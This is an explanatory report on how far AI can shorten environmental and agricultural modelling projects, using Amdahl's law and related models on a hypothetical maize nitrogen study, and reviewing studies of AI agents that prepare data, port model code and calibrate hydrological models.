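# What limits how much AI can speed up scientific research projects: the case of environmental and agricultural modelling

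## The stages of an environmental or agricultural modelling project

Environmental and agricultural models are computer programs that simulate how crops, soil and water respond to the weather and to how people use the land. Researchers use them for questions that field experiments alone would answer too slowly or too expensively, such as how much fertiliser a field needs in a dry year, or whether a strip of trees along a stream would keep farm pollution out of the water. Most are process-based, meaning that they use equations to simulate physical or biological processes such as crop growth or river flow.

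AI now does much of the coding and data analysis in environmental and agricultural modelling, which used to take a scientist months. A project can still take years because its other stages depend on growing seasons, laboratories, funders and reviewers.

### What the models are for

The crop-modelling pioneer W. G. Duncan wrote in 1975 that a simulator is meant to answer the question "what would result if …?" Keating (2024) quotes the passage in *APSIM's origins and the forces shaping its first 30 years of evolution*. In it, Duncan adds that a simulator and old weather records let people gather experience of a new practice "without loss of time". This is true of the simulated seasons, but not of the real seasons a team needs before it can trust the simulator.

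APSIM, the Agricultural Production Systems Simulator, is one of the most widely used crop models. Australian researchers started it in the early 1990s, and by 2020/21 it had 4,863 registered non-commercial users. For each simulated day, it calculates how much sunlight the leaves intercept, converts that into new plant matter, and reduces the growth if the plant is under stress. It also tracks the water and nitrogen in each layer of soil, so a maize crop starts with the amounts left by the soybeans grown before it. A researcher can simulate the same field under thirty past years of weather at four fertiliser rates and compare the harvests and nitrogen losses. According to Keating, the Australian and Queensland governments rely on APSIM's nitrogen calculations for sugarcane in their programme to improve water quality on the Great Barrier Reef.

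SWAT, the Soil & Water Assessment Tool, simulates a whole river basin. The modeller divides the basin into patches of land, each with its own soil and crops. For each patch, the model calculates how much rain runs off, soaks in or evaporates, and how much soil, nitrogen and phosphorus the water carries towards the river. The current version, SWAT+, was last revised on 20 October 2026, according to the SWAT website. *Applied hydrologic models in the era of machine learning* (Williams, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lists the US Department of Agriculture among the model's users, and pollution control and studying the effects of climate and land-use change among its uses.

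### From the question to the harvest

A project begins with a question and a funder. OPTAIN, a European research project that used SWAT+, is a good example because its teams documented their delays. They asked which small measures, such as ponds, hedges and planted strips beside streams, best keep water and nutrients on farmland, and where to put them. They worked in 14 catchments (areas of land that each drain to one point on a river) across 12 countries. CORDIS, the EU's database of funded research, lists 22 participants besides the German coordinator. According to OPTAIN's summary, the project ran from September 2020 to February 2026 on almost 7 million euros.

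Once the funding arrives, the team hires people and secures access to the land. Landowners have to agree to any digging, and some sites need an official permit. OPTAIN also had to set up a group of local stakeholders in each catchment to work out with the modellers which measures to simulate.

The next stage is data collection. In *Evaluation of APSIM next generation for simulating winter wheat growth*, Pinto, Balboa and colleagues (2026) tested how well the crop model APSIM predicts the response of two Nebraska wheat varieties to nitrogen fertiliser. Four fertiliser rates and three repetitions required 24 plots a season. On five dates each season, they cut plants from every plot, separated the stems, leaves and ears, and dried them in an oven for at least a week. They also took soil cores before sowing. Researchers check a model's output against on-site measurements like these, which are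 called ground truth. The team sowed crops in the autumns of 2020, 2021 and 2022, but drought and pests destroyed the third, so the study has data from only two seasons.

### The work at the computer

*SWAT+ modeling protocol for the assessment of water and nutrient retention measures* (Schürz, Čerkasova and colleagues, 2022) gave all 14 OPTAIN teams the same instructions for the computer stages. These stages follow much the same order in most modelling projects.

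Data preparation comes first and can be the slow part. OPTAIN's model needed a map that showed every field. Some of the available maps were so detailed that modellers had to merge single houses and trees, while others lacked features that modellers had to add from aerial photographs. Piniewski, Strauch and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of NSWRM effectiveness under current and future climate*, call the land-use map by far the worst of their data problems. In their March 2024 update, they thought it very unlikely that this step could be automated, but they wrote that before the current generation of AI tools.

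Next the team builds the model. For OPTAIN, this meant dividing each catchment into 1,162 to 10,240 patches of land and connecting them so that water flowed from one to the next. Checks at this stage found winter crops that developed too fast and, in the German catchment, missing groundwater flow. Sometimes a model lacks a process the project needs, and someone has to write the code for it. *Simulating nitrogen dynamics for sustainable farming systems* (Verburg et al.) describes how developers built a prototype of ammonia volatilisation, the escape of fertiliser nitrogen into the air as a gas, and are now adding it to the official release of APSIM.

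The modeller then calibrates the model, adjusting its parameters until its output matches observations. OPTAIN's modellers did this in two rounds. They first brought average crop yields and the overall water balance to realistic levels, then matched the model to measured records of streamflow, sediment and nutrients. For streamflow alone, the recommended procedure varies about 20 parameters at once and runs the model with 1,000 to 2,000 combinations. The modeller looks at which combinations came closest, narrows the parameter ranges and runs the batch again. Computers make much larger searches possible. Pinto and colleagues ran roughly 900,000 simulations just to find starting values for the parameters that control when wheat reaches each stage of growth.

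Validation means testing a calibrated model against observations that the modeller did not use for calibration, because a model can match the data it was tuned on and still be wrong elsewhere. Pinto and colleagues tested APSIM against yield records from 29 combinations of site and year in five Nebraska counties. Its typical error was 14% of the average yield for one variety and 19% for the other, which they counted as good agreement.

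The team can run the scenarios that answer the original question only at this stage. Each OPTAIN team had to do 54 climate runs, because the project combined three emission pathways with six regional climate models and three time periods. The teams also simulated each retention measure in every place it could go.

By the end of March 2024, month 43 of the project, all 14 teams had prepared their data and 12 had a complete model. Six had completed validation, and seven had results on the measures. The whole package was originally due by month 36. The project was planned to last 60 months, but OPTAIN's *Common optimisation protocol* (2026) gives its duration as 66.

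### Writing, review and use

After the scenario runs, the team writes up its results and submits them to a journal for peer review. The journal received the Nebraska wheat study on 5 November 2025 and published it on 19 January 2026, less than eleven weeks later. But the first crop was sown in September 2020, about 64 months before publication, and the last season that produced data ended more than three years before submission. Neither growing the wheat nor reviewing the paper accounts for most of those 64 months, though the dates alone don't show what does.

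OPTAIN had a similar lag. Nine of its teams had calibrated their crop yields by March 2024. *Enhanced crop calibration for SWAT+* (2026), a journal paper covering ten of the catchments, came out 22 months later.

A published model may not be used. Keating, looking back on three decades of APSIM, found that farmers get value from a model only after they trust it, and that they want to use it to explore options more than to receive a prescription. Agencies can also have formal requirements. Williams and colleagues point out that the US Federal Emergency Management Agency publishes a list of accepted water models for its flood-insurance maps, so a better model has to get onto the list before it can be used for those maps.

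### Where the stages loop back

According to textbook accounts of modelling, these stages should not be read as a straight line. Jakeman, Letcher and Norton (2006) call the steps iterative in the title of the standard account, *Ten iterative steps in development and evaluation of environmental models*. Hamilton, Powell and colleagues (2019) add in *Ecological models* that a team can return to an earlier step at any point because of new information.

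Some of these loops involve only computer work. If a model fails validation, modellers recalibrate it, or revise its structure if the fault lies there. Reviewers may also ask for another scenario. Other loops require fieldwork, as when OPTAIN's Polish and Hungarian teams had to take more measurements because their streamflow records were not good enough for calibration.

In the most disruptive loop that Piniewski and colleagues describe, the project had to return from the scenario stage to data preparation. It had delivered its climate datasets in February 2022, but nobody could test them with SWAT+ until the first models were running in early 2023. That March, the Warsaw team found that the data overstated rainfall by up to 30% and that maximum temperatures were off by as much as 5 °C. In the Polish catchment, simulated river flow was up to five times as high as with local weather records.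 Producing and checking a corrected dataset took three months.

The error went unnoticed for thirteen months because the step that would expose it came late. Faster model building would have exposed it sooner, so speeding up technical work can shorten a project by more than the time saved on the work itself. But if a team learns during validation in September that it should have measured soil nitrogen in June, it must wait until the next June, however fast the computer work goes.

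### Terms for counting time

Separating these effects takes a few terms.

*Technical work* is the computational part of a project, which consists of preparing data, writing code, calibrating and running models, and analysing output. In OPTAIN, it included running the 54 climate simulations and plotting the results.

*Working time* is the hours people spend on a task. Loading cut wheat into a drying oven might take a technician one hour.

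*Elapsed time* is the calendar time from the start to the end of a task or project, including waiting. The same wheat then had to dry, which took at least a week of elapsed time.

*Fixed time* is elapsed time that faster work cannot shorten. A team of any size would have had to wait until the following summer to harvest the winter wheat sown in September 2020.

The *critical path* is the chain of dependent steps that determines how long a project takes. Saving time on other steps does not end the project sooner. If a team finishes its plotting scripts a month early while the harvest samples are still in the laboratory, the project ends on the same day.

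### An illustration: 48 months on nitrogen losses from maize

This example project is hypothetical, and its round numbers are chosen for illustration. A university team wants to know how much nitrogen escapes from maize fields into groundwater and the air, and how much less would escape if farmers applied fertiliser later in the season. It plans to measure the losses in the field for two seasons, calibrate APSIM on the measurements, and simulate the alternative fertiliser timings. The grant starts in October.

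| Months | Length | Stage | Calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 6 months | Staffing and permits | October to March |
| 7–26 | 20 months | Two growing seasons, with sample processing | April to November of the next year |
| 27–40 | 14 months | Technical work | December to January, a little over a year later |
| 41–48 | 8 months | Writing and review | February to September |

The project timeline starts when the funder approves the proposal. It excludes the months spent writing the proposal and waiting for a decision, and any later use of the results by farmers or agencies. The 20 months in the field are mostly fixed, because maize grows once a year in this climate and the second season cannot start before the second spring.

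The table also shows the four stages running one after another, which puts all of them on the critical path. In practice, teams overlap them, so a modeller can prepare soil maps and set up APSIM while the first crop is growing. The more technical work is done alongside other stages, the less of it remains on the critical path. Faster technical work therefore helps most when the stages don't overlap.

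The technical work is also the simplest place to start. In August 2025, The Star's *AI is fast-tracking climate research* described researchers training AI models to do routine tasks that would otherwise take several people weeks or months, and AI has become far more capable since. If AI makes the 14 months of technical work very short, what happens to the 48 months?

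## How much a whole project gains when one part speeds up

If AI does the example project's 14 months of technical work ten times faster, that work takes 1.4 months and the whole project takes 35.4 months instead of 48. That is a speed-up of 1.36×, where speed-up means the old elapsed time divided by the new. If the technical work took no time, the project would still last 34 months, a speed-up of 1.41×, because hiring, two maize seasons, writing and review would take as long as before.

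### Amdahl's law

The rule behind these numbers comes from computer design. Amdahl (1967), a computer designer at IBM, disagreed with engineers who argued that single computers had reached their limits and that big gains would only come from connecting many of them. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed were for "housekeeping", the work of managing data, which seemed to have to happen in sequence. Amdahl thought a special-purpose machine might halve the housekeeping but was unlikely to cut it to a third. If it were halved, a fifth of the original work would remain, so the job could run at most five times faster even if everything else took no time. He put the ceiling at five to seven times the original speed.

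Amdahl's paper contains no equations, but the formula that people now call Amdahl's law takes only a few steps. Let the old project take 1 unit of time. Call the share of it that gets faster *f*, and call the factor by which it gets faster *S*. The rest of the project still takes 1 − *f*. The faster part takes *f*/*S*. Dividing the old time by the new gives:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*S*)

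As *S* grows, *f*/*S* shrinks towards zero, and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − *f*) without ever passing it.

In the example project, technical work takes 14 of the 48 months, so *f* is 0.29. AI that doubles the pace of this work saves 7 months, and AI that makes it ten times faster saves 12.6 months. Even infinitely fast AI would save only another 1.4 months.

In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, the engineer Karthik Duraisamy applied the same formula to whole fields. He guessed that AI could speed up perhaps 90% of what slows pure mathematics, which gives a limit of 10×. For commercial aviation he guessed 30%, which gives a limit of 1.4×, because companies still have to test prototypes, convince regulators and replace fleets. The example project's share is close to aviation's. These shares are rough, but errors in low shares change the limit much less than errors in high ones. If the aviation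 share were 40%, the limit would rise only to 1.7×, whereas raising the mathematics share from 90% to 95% would double its limit to 20×.

The tenfold figure for technical work is also an assumption, and the same reasoning applies to the parts of that work. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) treats the decisions that need a person's judgement as the part of a task that AI cannot speed up. If those decisions take up a tenth of the time spent on technical work, AI can make that work at most ten times faster, however good it is. The model is deliberately simple, and Liang expects it to break down if AI learns a person's intentions during a task.

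### Speeding up the other stages

The example's stages run one after another, so their times add up, and each stage can speed up by a different factor. If staffing and permits take 3 months instead of 6, and writing and review take 4 instead of 8, those stages total 7 months. With technical work at 1.4 months and the field seasons unchanged, the project takes 28.4 months, a speed-up of 1.69×.

Halving those two administrative stages saves 7 months whether or not the team uses AI for the technical work, but the saving is a larger share of a shorter project. It speeds up the original 48-month project by 1.17× and the 35.4-month AI-assisted project by 1.25×. The field seasons take up 42% of the original project, 56% of the AI-assisted one, and 70% of the 28.4-month project with both changes. If every other stage took no time, the project would still last 20 months, so the speed-up cannot exceed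 2.4×.

A team that halves the time spent on all three stages outside the field also finishes in 34 months, the same as if technical work were infinitely fast. The two match because technical work makes up exactly half of the 28 months outside the field.

### When the technical work overlaps with the field seasons

Now suppose the modeller does 6 of the 14 months of technical work while the maize is growing. The project then takes 42 months without AI.

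If AI makes technical work ten times faster, the 8 months of it that remain on the critical path shrink to 0.8, and the project takes 34.8 months instead of 42, a 1.21× speedup. A well-organised team therefore gains less from AI than a badly organised one, and with AI the two finish within three weeks of each other.

Dropping one of the two field seasons, which needs no AI, would shorten the 20-month field period to 8 months, because a single season runs from April to November and the team would no longer have to wait through the winter between seasons. In the project without overlap, the 12 months saved are almost as much as making technical work ten times faster would save. In the project with overlap, they are far more than the 7.2 months saved by faster technical work. However, the team would have only one year of weather on which to calibrate and test its model.

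| Version of the example project | Months | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| **Stages one after another** | 48 | |
| Technical work 2× faster | 41 | 1.17× |
| Technical work 10× faster | 35.4 | 1.36× |
| Technical work infinitely fast | 34 | 1.41× |
| Technical work 10× faster; staffing, permits, writing and review 2× faster | 28.4 | 1.69× |
| One field season instead of two, no AI | 36 | 1.33× |
| **6 technical months overlap with the field seasons** | 42 | |
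| Technical work 10× faster | 34.8 | 1.21× |
| One field season instead of two, no AI | 30 | 1.40× |

### An estimate from biomedical research

The closest published estimate for whole projects comes from biomedicine, not from modelling. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, use a version of Amdahl's formula that gives fixed time a term of its own:

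total research time = compressible time ÷ acceleration factor + non-compressible time

Non-compressible time is fixed time, such as the weeks that cells take to grow or a tumour takes to develop.

They apply the formula to a hypothetical 36-month project, about the length of a PhD, with 24 months of cognitive work (reading, designing experiments, analysing, writing) and 12 months of laboratory work, 3 of which are fixed. If AI doubles the pace of everything except the fixed time, the project takes 19.5 months, a speed-up of 1.8×. If cognitive work goes 100 times faster and laboratory work stays the same, the speed-up is 3×. If cognitive work goes 100 times faster and laboratory work, apart from the fixed months, goes 25 times faster, the project takes 3.6 months, a speed-up of 10×. The 3 fixed months then take up 83% of the project, compared with 8% originally.

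The factors come from 20 speed-ups that the team found in 16 publications. Most were either below 3× or very high (above 10× for laboratory tasks and above 50× for cognitive ones). The team took 2× as what AI could already do across a project, and 100× and 25× as what much better AI might do. Their search ended in March 2025, so the 2× describes AI that is now old. The high factors mostly come from narrow tasks under good conditions. One system, BioResearcher, reportedly completed a full cycle of computational research in about 8 hours instead of 7 to 14 weeks, a speed-up of 150× to 300×. At 300×, the 14 months of technical work in the maize project would take a day and a half, but the whole project would still take 34 months.

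Hebenstreit and colleagues also surveyed eight biomedical researchers who had each led a project published in a leading journal. The projects had taken 72 months on average, twice as long as the made-up one, and 73% of that time had gone on cognitive work. All seven who answered the question thought a 100× speed-up was too high for designing experiments, and seven of the eight thought 25× was too high for carrying them out. They were more open to large speed-ups in paperwork. With so few respondents, the survey is mainly useful as a check that the example's two-thirds share of cognitive work was plausible.

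That share depends on what counts as cognitive. The only physical task on the team's list is carrying out the experiments. The team counts ethics approval, permits and the whole publication process as cognitive, which implies that the months a manuscript spends waiting for reviewers could shrink by a factor of 100. One of the surveyed researchers objected that "the speed of publication with peer review" cannot change.

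The maize project's overall speed-up depends on which months count as compressible. By the biomedical team's classification, 28 of its 48 months do, and speeding those up 100-fold shortens the project to 20.3 months, a speed-up of 2.4×. If the 6 months of staffing and permits and, say, half of the 8 months of writing and review are treated as fixed, the same 100-fold speed-up of the remaining compressible months shortens the project to 30.2 months, or 1.6×.

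Hebenstreit and colleagues acknowledge that their formula leaves out parallel work and delays, which they believe roughly cancel out. The two may cancel in a project's length, but both reduce the speed-up. If the maize project with 6 months of overlap also has a 6-month delay that AI cannot shorten, such as a late permit, it takes 48 months, the same as the original. With technical work done ten times faster, it takes 40.8 months, a speed-up of only 1.18× instead of 1.36×. The speed-up is smaller because the overlap had already moved some technical work off the critical path, and the delay added time that AI cannot reduce.

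### Bottlenecks in a research budget

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) measures how much progress each dollar of research spending buys. The answer depends on three quantities: the share of research tasks that machines, including AI, can do; how productive the machines are at those tasks; and θ (theta), which sets how strongly the slowest tasks hold back the rest. A lower θ means stronger bottlenecks, which are steps that limit the pace of the whole however fast the other steps become.

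In Jones's model the rate of progress is proportional to a kind of average of what all the tasks produce:

rate of progress ∝ (average of *r*^θ)^(1/θ)

*r* is the output of a single task, and θ decides which kind of average is used. If two equally important tasks each produce 1 and one of them improves without limit, the ordinary average (θ = 1) also grows without limit, but the harmonic mean (θ = −1) can never exceed 2. Similarly, a driver who crosses half of a route in no time still has to drive the other half, so the trip takes at least half as long as before. This is Amdahl's law, which Jones points out is the θ = −1 case.

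About a third of research and development spending goes on things other than labour, according to the American and OECD figures that Jones uses. If machines became infinitely productive at all the tasks this spending covers, then with θ = −1, progress would speed up by a factor of (1 − 1/3)^−2 = 2.25.

Amdahl's formula with *f* = 1/3 would give only 1.5×, because it leaves out the change in the budget. Perfect machines remove the third of the hold-up that machine tasks were causing, which gives the 1.5×. They also free the third of the budget that was spent on machines. The laboratory can spend that money on the tasks people do and get 1.5 times as much of them done, so the total gain is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25×.

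Much of the non-labour spending goes on things that AI can't replace, such as soil corers, drying ovens and buildings, and better software does not make any of them infinitely productive. If AI covers only half of the non-labour tasks, Jones's limit falls to 1.44×.

The limits rise quickly once AI takes over work that people do now. If machines are infinitely productive and also take over a quarter of the human tasks, the limit is 4×. If they take over 90%, it is 225×. A tenfold speedup requires AI to do roughly half of the human tasks, no matter how intelligent it is. Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them.

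The square roots of these limits are a better guide to how much faster a project can finish: 1.5× instead of 2.25×, 1.2× instead of 1.44×, and 2× instead of 4×. These are the limits if the money saved can't be used to speed up other work. A team that saves on coding can hire another field technician, but it still has to wait for the second spring.

Jones's evidence that θ is about −1 comes mainly from an earlier study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields from how research output changed with the people who contributed to it. θ was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median field. But the study compared people with one another, not people with machines, so applying its result to AI is an assumption. The value for environmental or agricultural modelling could also be some way from the median.

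The 2.25× figure changes moderately with θ, falling to 1.8× at θ = −2 and rising to 3.4× at θ = −0.5. The ceiling disappears only as θ approaches zero.

Jones also argues from history. Inverting the matrix for one large regression would take a lifetime by hand and takes a computer a minute, yet economics did not advance millions of times faster. Similarly, in crop modelling, the Nebraska wheat study ran about 900,000 simulations but still took more than five years from first sowing to publication. These examples don't establish that θ is −1, but they are hard to reconcile with weak bottlenecks.

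### Why the remaining tasks become worth more

Amdahl's formula and Jones's model treat the human tasks as unchanged. In practice, a modeller who no longer writes code has more time for other tasks. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study how people use that time.

The O-ring model is named after the rubber seal that failed and caused the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The model multiplies the qualities of the tasks together, so if one task is worthless, the final product is too, however good the others are. The rainfall error in OPTAIN is an example, since careful calibration could not have made up for running the scenarios on the wrong rainfall.

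*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, by the economist Alex Imas and a co-author, models a worker who divides a fixed number of hours equally among the tasks of a job. The quality of each task rises with the hours it gets, and the qualities multiply to give the quality of the output. A modeller with 40 hours and four tasks (writing code, calibrating the model, checking the field data, and working out what the results mean for farmers) would spend 10 hours on each. If AI takes over the coding and the calibration, the other two tasks get 20 hours each. In the model, their quality doubles, so the output becomes four times as good, provided that AI does its tasks as well as the modeller did. If AI did each of its two tasks only half as well, the output would be as good as before.

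Multiplication also makes the remaining tasks more valuable. An extra hour spent checking field data improves a project in proportion to the quality of its other parts, so it adds more when the coding and calibration are excellent than when they are sloppy. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that a worker's income can rise when machines take over part of the job. They also find that automating one task changes the return on automating the others, so employers may do best to automate several tasks together.

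The order of the tasks also matters. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gains from AI depend on whether the steps that suit it are next to each other in the workflow, as well as on how many there are. This favours technical work, where data preparation, coding, calibration and analysis mostly follow one another. But if a person has to approve the land-use map before calibration can start, the AI's output goes unused until that person reviews it.

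All this concerns the quality of people's work, and it applies only partly to how long a project takes. Hours saved on coding can go into checking data, hiring or writing, which may end the project sooner if those tasks lie on the critical path, but they cannot shorten the time maize takes to grow.

### When a team does more with faster technical work

In Amdahl's formula, the amount of work is fixed. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that hardly anyone uses a faster computer to do the same amount of work. Gustafson's group at Sandia National Laboratories had a machine with 1,024 processors and three programs in which the sequential part took 0.4% to 0.8% of the time. By Amdahl's formula, the programs should have run roughly 110 to 200 times faster than on one processor. The group measured speed-ups of 1,016× to 1,021×.

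They got these numbers by giving the larger machine larger problems. People who simulate physical systems choose how fine a grid to use and how many time steps to calculate, and with more computing power they choose more of both. Run time stays about the same and the problem grows. Gustafson therefore measured how long the enlarged problem would have taken on a single processor:

scaled speed-up = *N* + (1 − *N*) × *s*′

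*N* is the number of processors, and *s*′ is the share of its run time that the large machine spends on the sequential part.

The maize team could do the same by keeping the full 48 months, including 14 for technical work, and using AI that speeds up technical work tenfold to do ten times as much of it. The other stages take 34 of the 48 months, so *s*′ is 0.71. The project would then include work that would have taken 174 months without AI, a scaled speed-up of 3.6×.

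The project would be better, because the team could try dozens of fertiliser timings instead of a few, or run a second crop model to see whether the two agree. But 3.6× is the increase in work done, and findings would increase by less. The team learns less from the hundredth timing than from the third, and every simulation relies on the same two seasons of measurements.

More technical work might also change the size of the other stages. Simulations could show in advance which plots and sampling dates would be most informative, and perhaps that one season is enough. Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately left two such changes out of their estimate: replacing experiments with simulations and using AI to choose fewer experiments. They note that these could shrink the fixed time that dominates their fastest scenario. Duraisamy allows that the shares might shift once AI passes some threshold.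 The shares can also shift the other way. Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall's example of particle physics, where computers transformed key tasks but people still do a large share of the important ones.

Technical work makes up a larger share of a project that has no field stage. If the maize team could use another group's measurements, its project would take 28 months. Making the technical work ten times faster would cut that to 15.4 months, a speed-up of 1.8×.

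Faster technical work can also save more time than the formula predicts, because it exposes mistakes sooner, as it would have done with OPTAIN's rainfall data. In the maize project, only four months, December to March, separate the first season from the second. The technical work fits into that gap if it takes 1.4 months rather than 14. The team could then calibrate the model on the first season's data over the winter, find out that it should have measured soil nitrogen in June, and do so the following June. With slower technical work, the team would find this out after the second harvest and need a third season, which would stretch the project to about 60 months. Finishing in 35.4 months instead is a speed-up of 1.7×. A project saves this extra time only if it made a mistake that the first season's data can reveal.

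### More projects at once

A research group can also use the time it saves to start other projects. Suppose one modeller does the technical work for all of a group's maize projects, and nothing else limits the group's output. If that work takes 14 months per project, the group finishes one project every 14 months. If it takes 1.4 months, the group finishes one about every six weeks. Output rises tenfold, but each project still takes 35.4 months, which is only 1.36× faster than before.

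Laboratory automation can also increase output more than speed. Hebenstreit and colleagues reviewed a source in which an automated chemistry workflow carried out 688 experiments in 8 days. A person would have needed about half a day for each, so the workflow produced about 40 times the output. But the equipment ran day and night and handled 16 samples at a time, so a chemist waiting for one result would not have had it 40 times sooner. Hebenstreit and colleagues call for reporting standards that clearly distinguish output from speed.

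Which of them matters depends on who is asking. An agency that funds hundreds of studies may care most about how many it gets each year. A water authority that needs to know whether later fertiliser would protect its wells has to wait for one project to end. For tenfold output, the group must finish a project every six weeks. Since each takes 35.4 months, it must have about 25 under way at once, compared with three or four before, and each needs a grant, permits, plots of maize and somebody to run it.

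## What AI does for coding, calibration and analysis

The maize project shrinks to 35.4 months only if AI makes its technical work ten times faster, counting the time spent on checking. AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out many-step tasks with little or no human input between steps, can now take a computer-only study from question to findings. In *HydroMind*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had an agent do this for four open questions about river modelling, giving it only data and, for two of the questions, some starting code. Depending on the set-up, between 5% and 30% of its claims failed a recheck. The amount a person has to check differs from step to step.

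### Finding and harmonising datasets

*AQUAH* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a flood-modelling system that starts from a one-sentence request naming a river basin and a period. One agent downloads terrain maps and records of rainfall, evaporation and river flow. Another looks at the maps and picks the gauge, or flow-measuring station, where the model will be compared with the river. A third reads manuals and proposes starting parameters. According to the paper's supplement, the system clips every map to the basin and puts them all on a common grid before running the model. It then writes a PDF report.

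Hydrologists and an AI judge scored AQUAH's reports, which averaged 6.1 to 7.0 out of 10 depending on the language model. The simulation results scored lowest, at 4.7 to 5.9. This is unsurprising because AQUAH guesses the parameters and calibrates them only if a user asks for changes.

AQUAH works mainly in the contiguous United States, where agencies publish the data in standard formats. If a file is missing, AQUAH notifies the user and fills in a default value, and someone has to decide whether that value makes sense. Many projects have messier data, as OPTAIN did with its land-use maps. In *How are reseachers using AI in Earth Observation workflows today?*, a thread on a forum for geoscientists, one respondent called matching grids and map projections the biggest time sink and the part where AI helps least, because the conventions are scattered across many documents. The respondent also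 said that AI tools had picked defaults that corrupted the numbers without any error message.

That is one person's experience, but it suggests checking units, plausible ranges, gaps, and maps from before and after regridding. An agent can write such checks in minutes. Whether they catch a mistake depends on what the team compares the data with. The error in OPTAIN's rainfall data was easy to miss in a range check but obvious when compared with local weather records.

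### Writing and translating model code

Much environmental modelling software has few users, so little of it appears in language models' training data. In *Modelling buddy*, Perraud, Freebairn and colleagues (2025) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, asked AI to write code for Swift2, their streamflow package. Without documentation, the AI refused or invented code that did not work. With the manual in its prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, produced a valid basic simulation but reached its text limit when the team moved on to calibration. In HydroMind, a newer agent wrote a neural network that corrects itself using recent river measurements, and added it to the toolkit that Fang and colleagues had supplied.

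Translating an old model into a modern programming language is a much bigger job. In *An Ocean Model Ported by a Large Language Model*, Koldunov, Cheedela and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to translate FESOM2, a global ocean and sea ice model, from Fortran to C++ so that it could run on graphics processors. Such translations have usually taken specialists years. This one covered about 74,000 lines, and the team saved new code to the project on 17 days.

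An earlier attempt had failed because small changes meant to improve the original code piled up. This time the team told the AI to translate line by line and change nothing. They also made an intermediate version in C so they could tell translation mistakes from mistakes in running the code on many processors at once. Over five simulated years, the C version's sea-surface temperatures differed from the original's by 0.006 °C on average.

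One mistake shows why the tests had to be long. The translated code set a stabilising constant to 0.000000001 where the original had 0.1. The model ran normally for about 110 simulated days and then became unstable in the central Arctic, but only at the long time step that researchers use for real runs. Because of a misleading comment in the code, it took several more sessions to find the cause. People set the strategy, reviewed the AI's plans and recognised errors that the automatic tests had flagged but not explained.

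The length of a program is no longer much of an obstacle to porting it. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how one engineer supervising Claude ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to Rust in 11 days. Bun had about 535,000 lines, twice as many as FESOM2 with all its optional parts. A port of a scientific model also has to preserve the physics, and old models often lack tests to check this.

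Lahlou, Hawkins and Gentine (2026), in *Systematic LLM Translation of Legacy Scientific Code to Differentiable Frameworks*, had agents build tests before translating a 19,000-line model of how a plant canopy exchanges heat, water and carbon with the air. The agents ran parts of the Fortran code on fixed inputs, saved the outputs, and then rewrote each translated part until its outputs matched. In the final debugging phase, they fixed 81% of 48 recorded bugs at the first attempt. People spent an estimated 10 to 15 hours supervising that phase, or less than 20 minutes for each of its 46 sessions.

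The new version can calculate how its output responds to all of its parameters at once, so a calibration program can adjust each one in the right direction. In a test, calibration with this information recovered the parameters in an eighth of the steps needed by a method without it. Most of this benefit will go to later projects that use the model. The maize team would use APSIM as it is, and AI would mainly help the team with smaller jobs, such as adding a missing process.

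### Calibration

*HydroAgent* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of AI on calibration. It used CREST, a model that US National Weather Service forecasters rely on for flash-flood warnings. CREST has 13 parameters, such as how much water the soil can hold and how fast water moves down the channel, and the agents adjusted 11 of them. An expert needs hours to days to calibrate the model for one gauge.

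Nine AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all in use in April 2026, got the same task at four gauges, with basins from 329 to 40,792 square kilometres. An agent had up to 20 rounds per gauge and could try ten sets of parameters in each, within a two-hour limit. The score was the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), a standard measure of how well simulated river flow matches the observed flow:

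NSE = 1 − Σ(observed − simulated)² / Σ(observed − average observed)²

The Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) is 1 for a perfect simulation, 0 for one that does no better than predicting the average flow every hour, and negative for anything worse. Suppose a gauge records flows of 2, 4, 12 and 6 cubic metres per second, which average 6, and the model simulates 3, 4, 9 and 6. The squared errors add up to 10 and the squared distances from the average to 56, so the NSE is 1 − 10/56 = 0.82. Nine tenths of the squared error comes from the flood peak, because squaring gives large misses extra weight.

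These are the best scores at the gauge that Li, Yan and colleagues discuss in most detail:

| Calibrated by | Best NSE | Rounds used |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 0.85 | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.75 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.75 | 20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.73 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.67 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.63 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.61 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.25 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.16 | 1 |
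| GPT-5 | −0.19 | 3 |

In their abstract, Li, Yan and colleagues give the range from −0.16 to 0.75 as averages over all four gauges. Their results section gives the same numbers for this one gauge, as does the version submitted to the NeurIPS conference. The lowest score there is also −0.19, not −0.16. So the table describes one river basin of 329 square kilometres.

Opus 4.7 was the only model to match the expert at any gauge, and it did so only at the one with the largest basin. According to an appendix, however, no model there scored above the "satisfactory" range, which ends at 0.70. If both statements are correct, the expert also scored low at that gauge.

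The weaker scores had several causes. Some AI models stopped after one or two rounds, although 18 or more remained. Some proposed impossible values, such as a negative share of paved ground. Even the best sometimes diagnosed a problem correctly and then changed the wrong parameter. For example, when the simulated river fell too quickly after a flood, they adjusted the channel instead of the soil. Better instructions and simple range checks would probably prevent the early stopping and the impossible values, but choosing the right parameter requires knowledge of the hydrological model.

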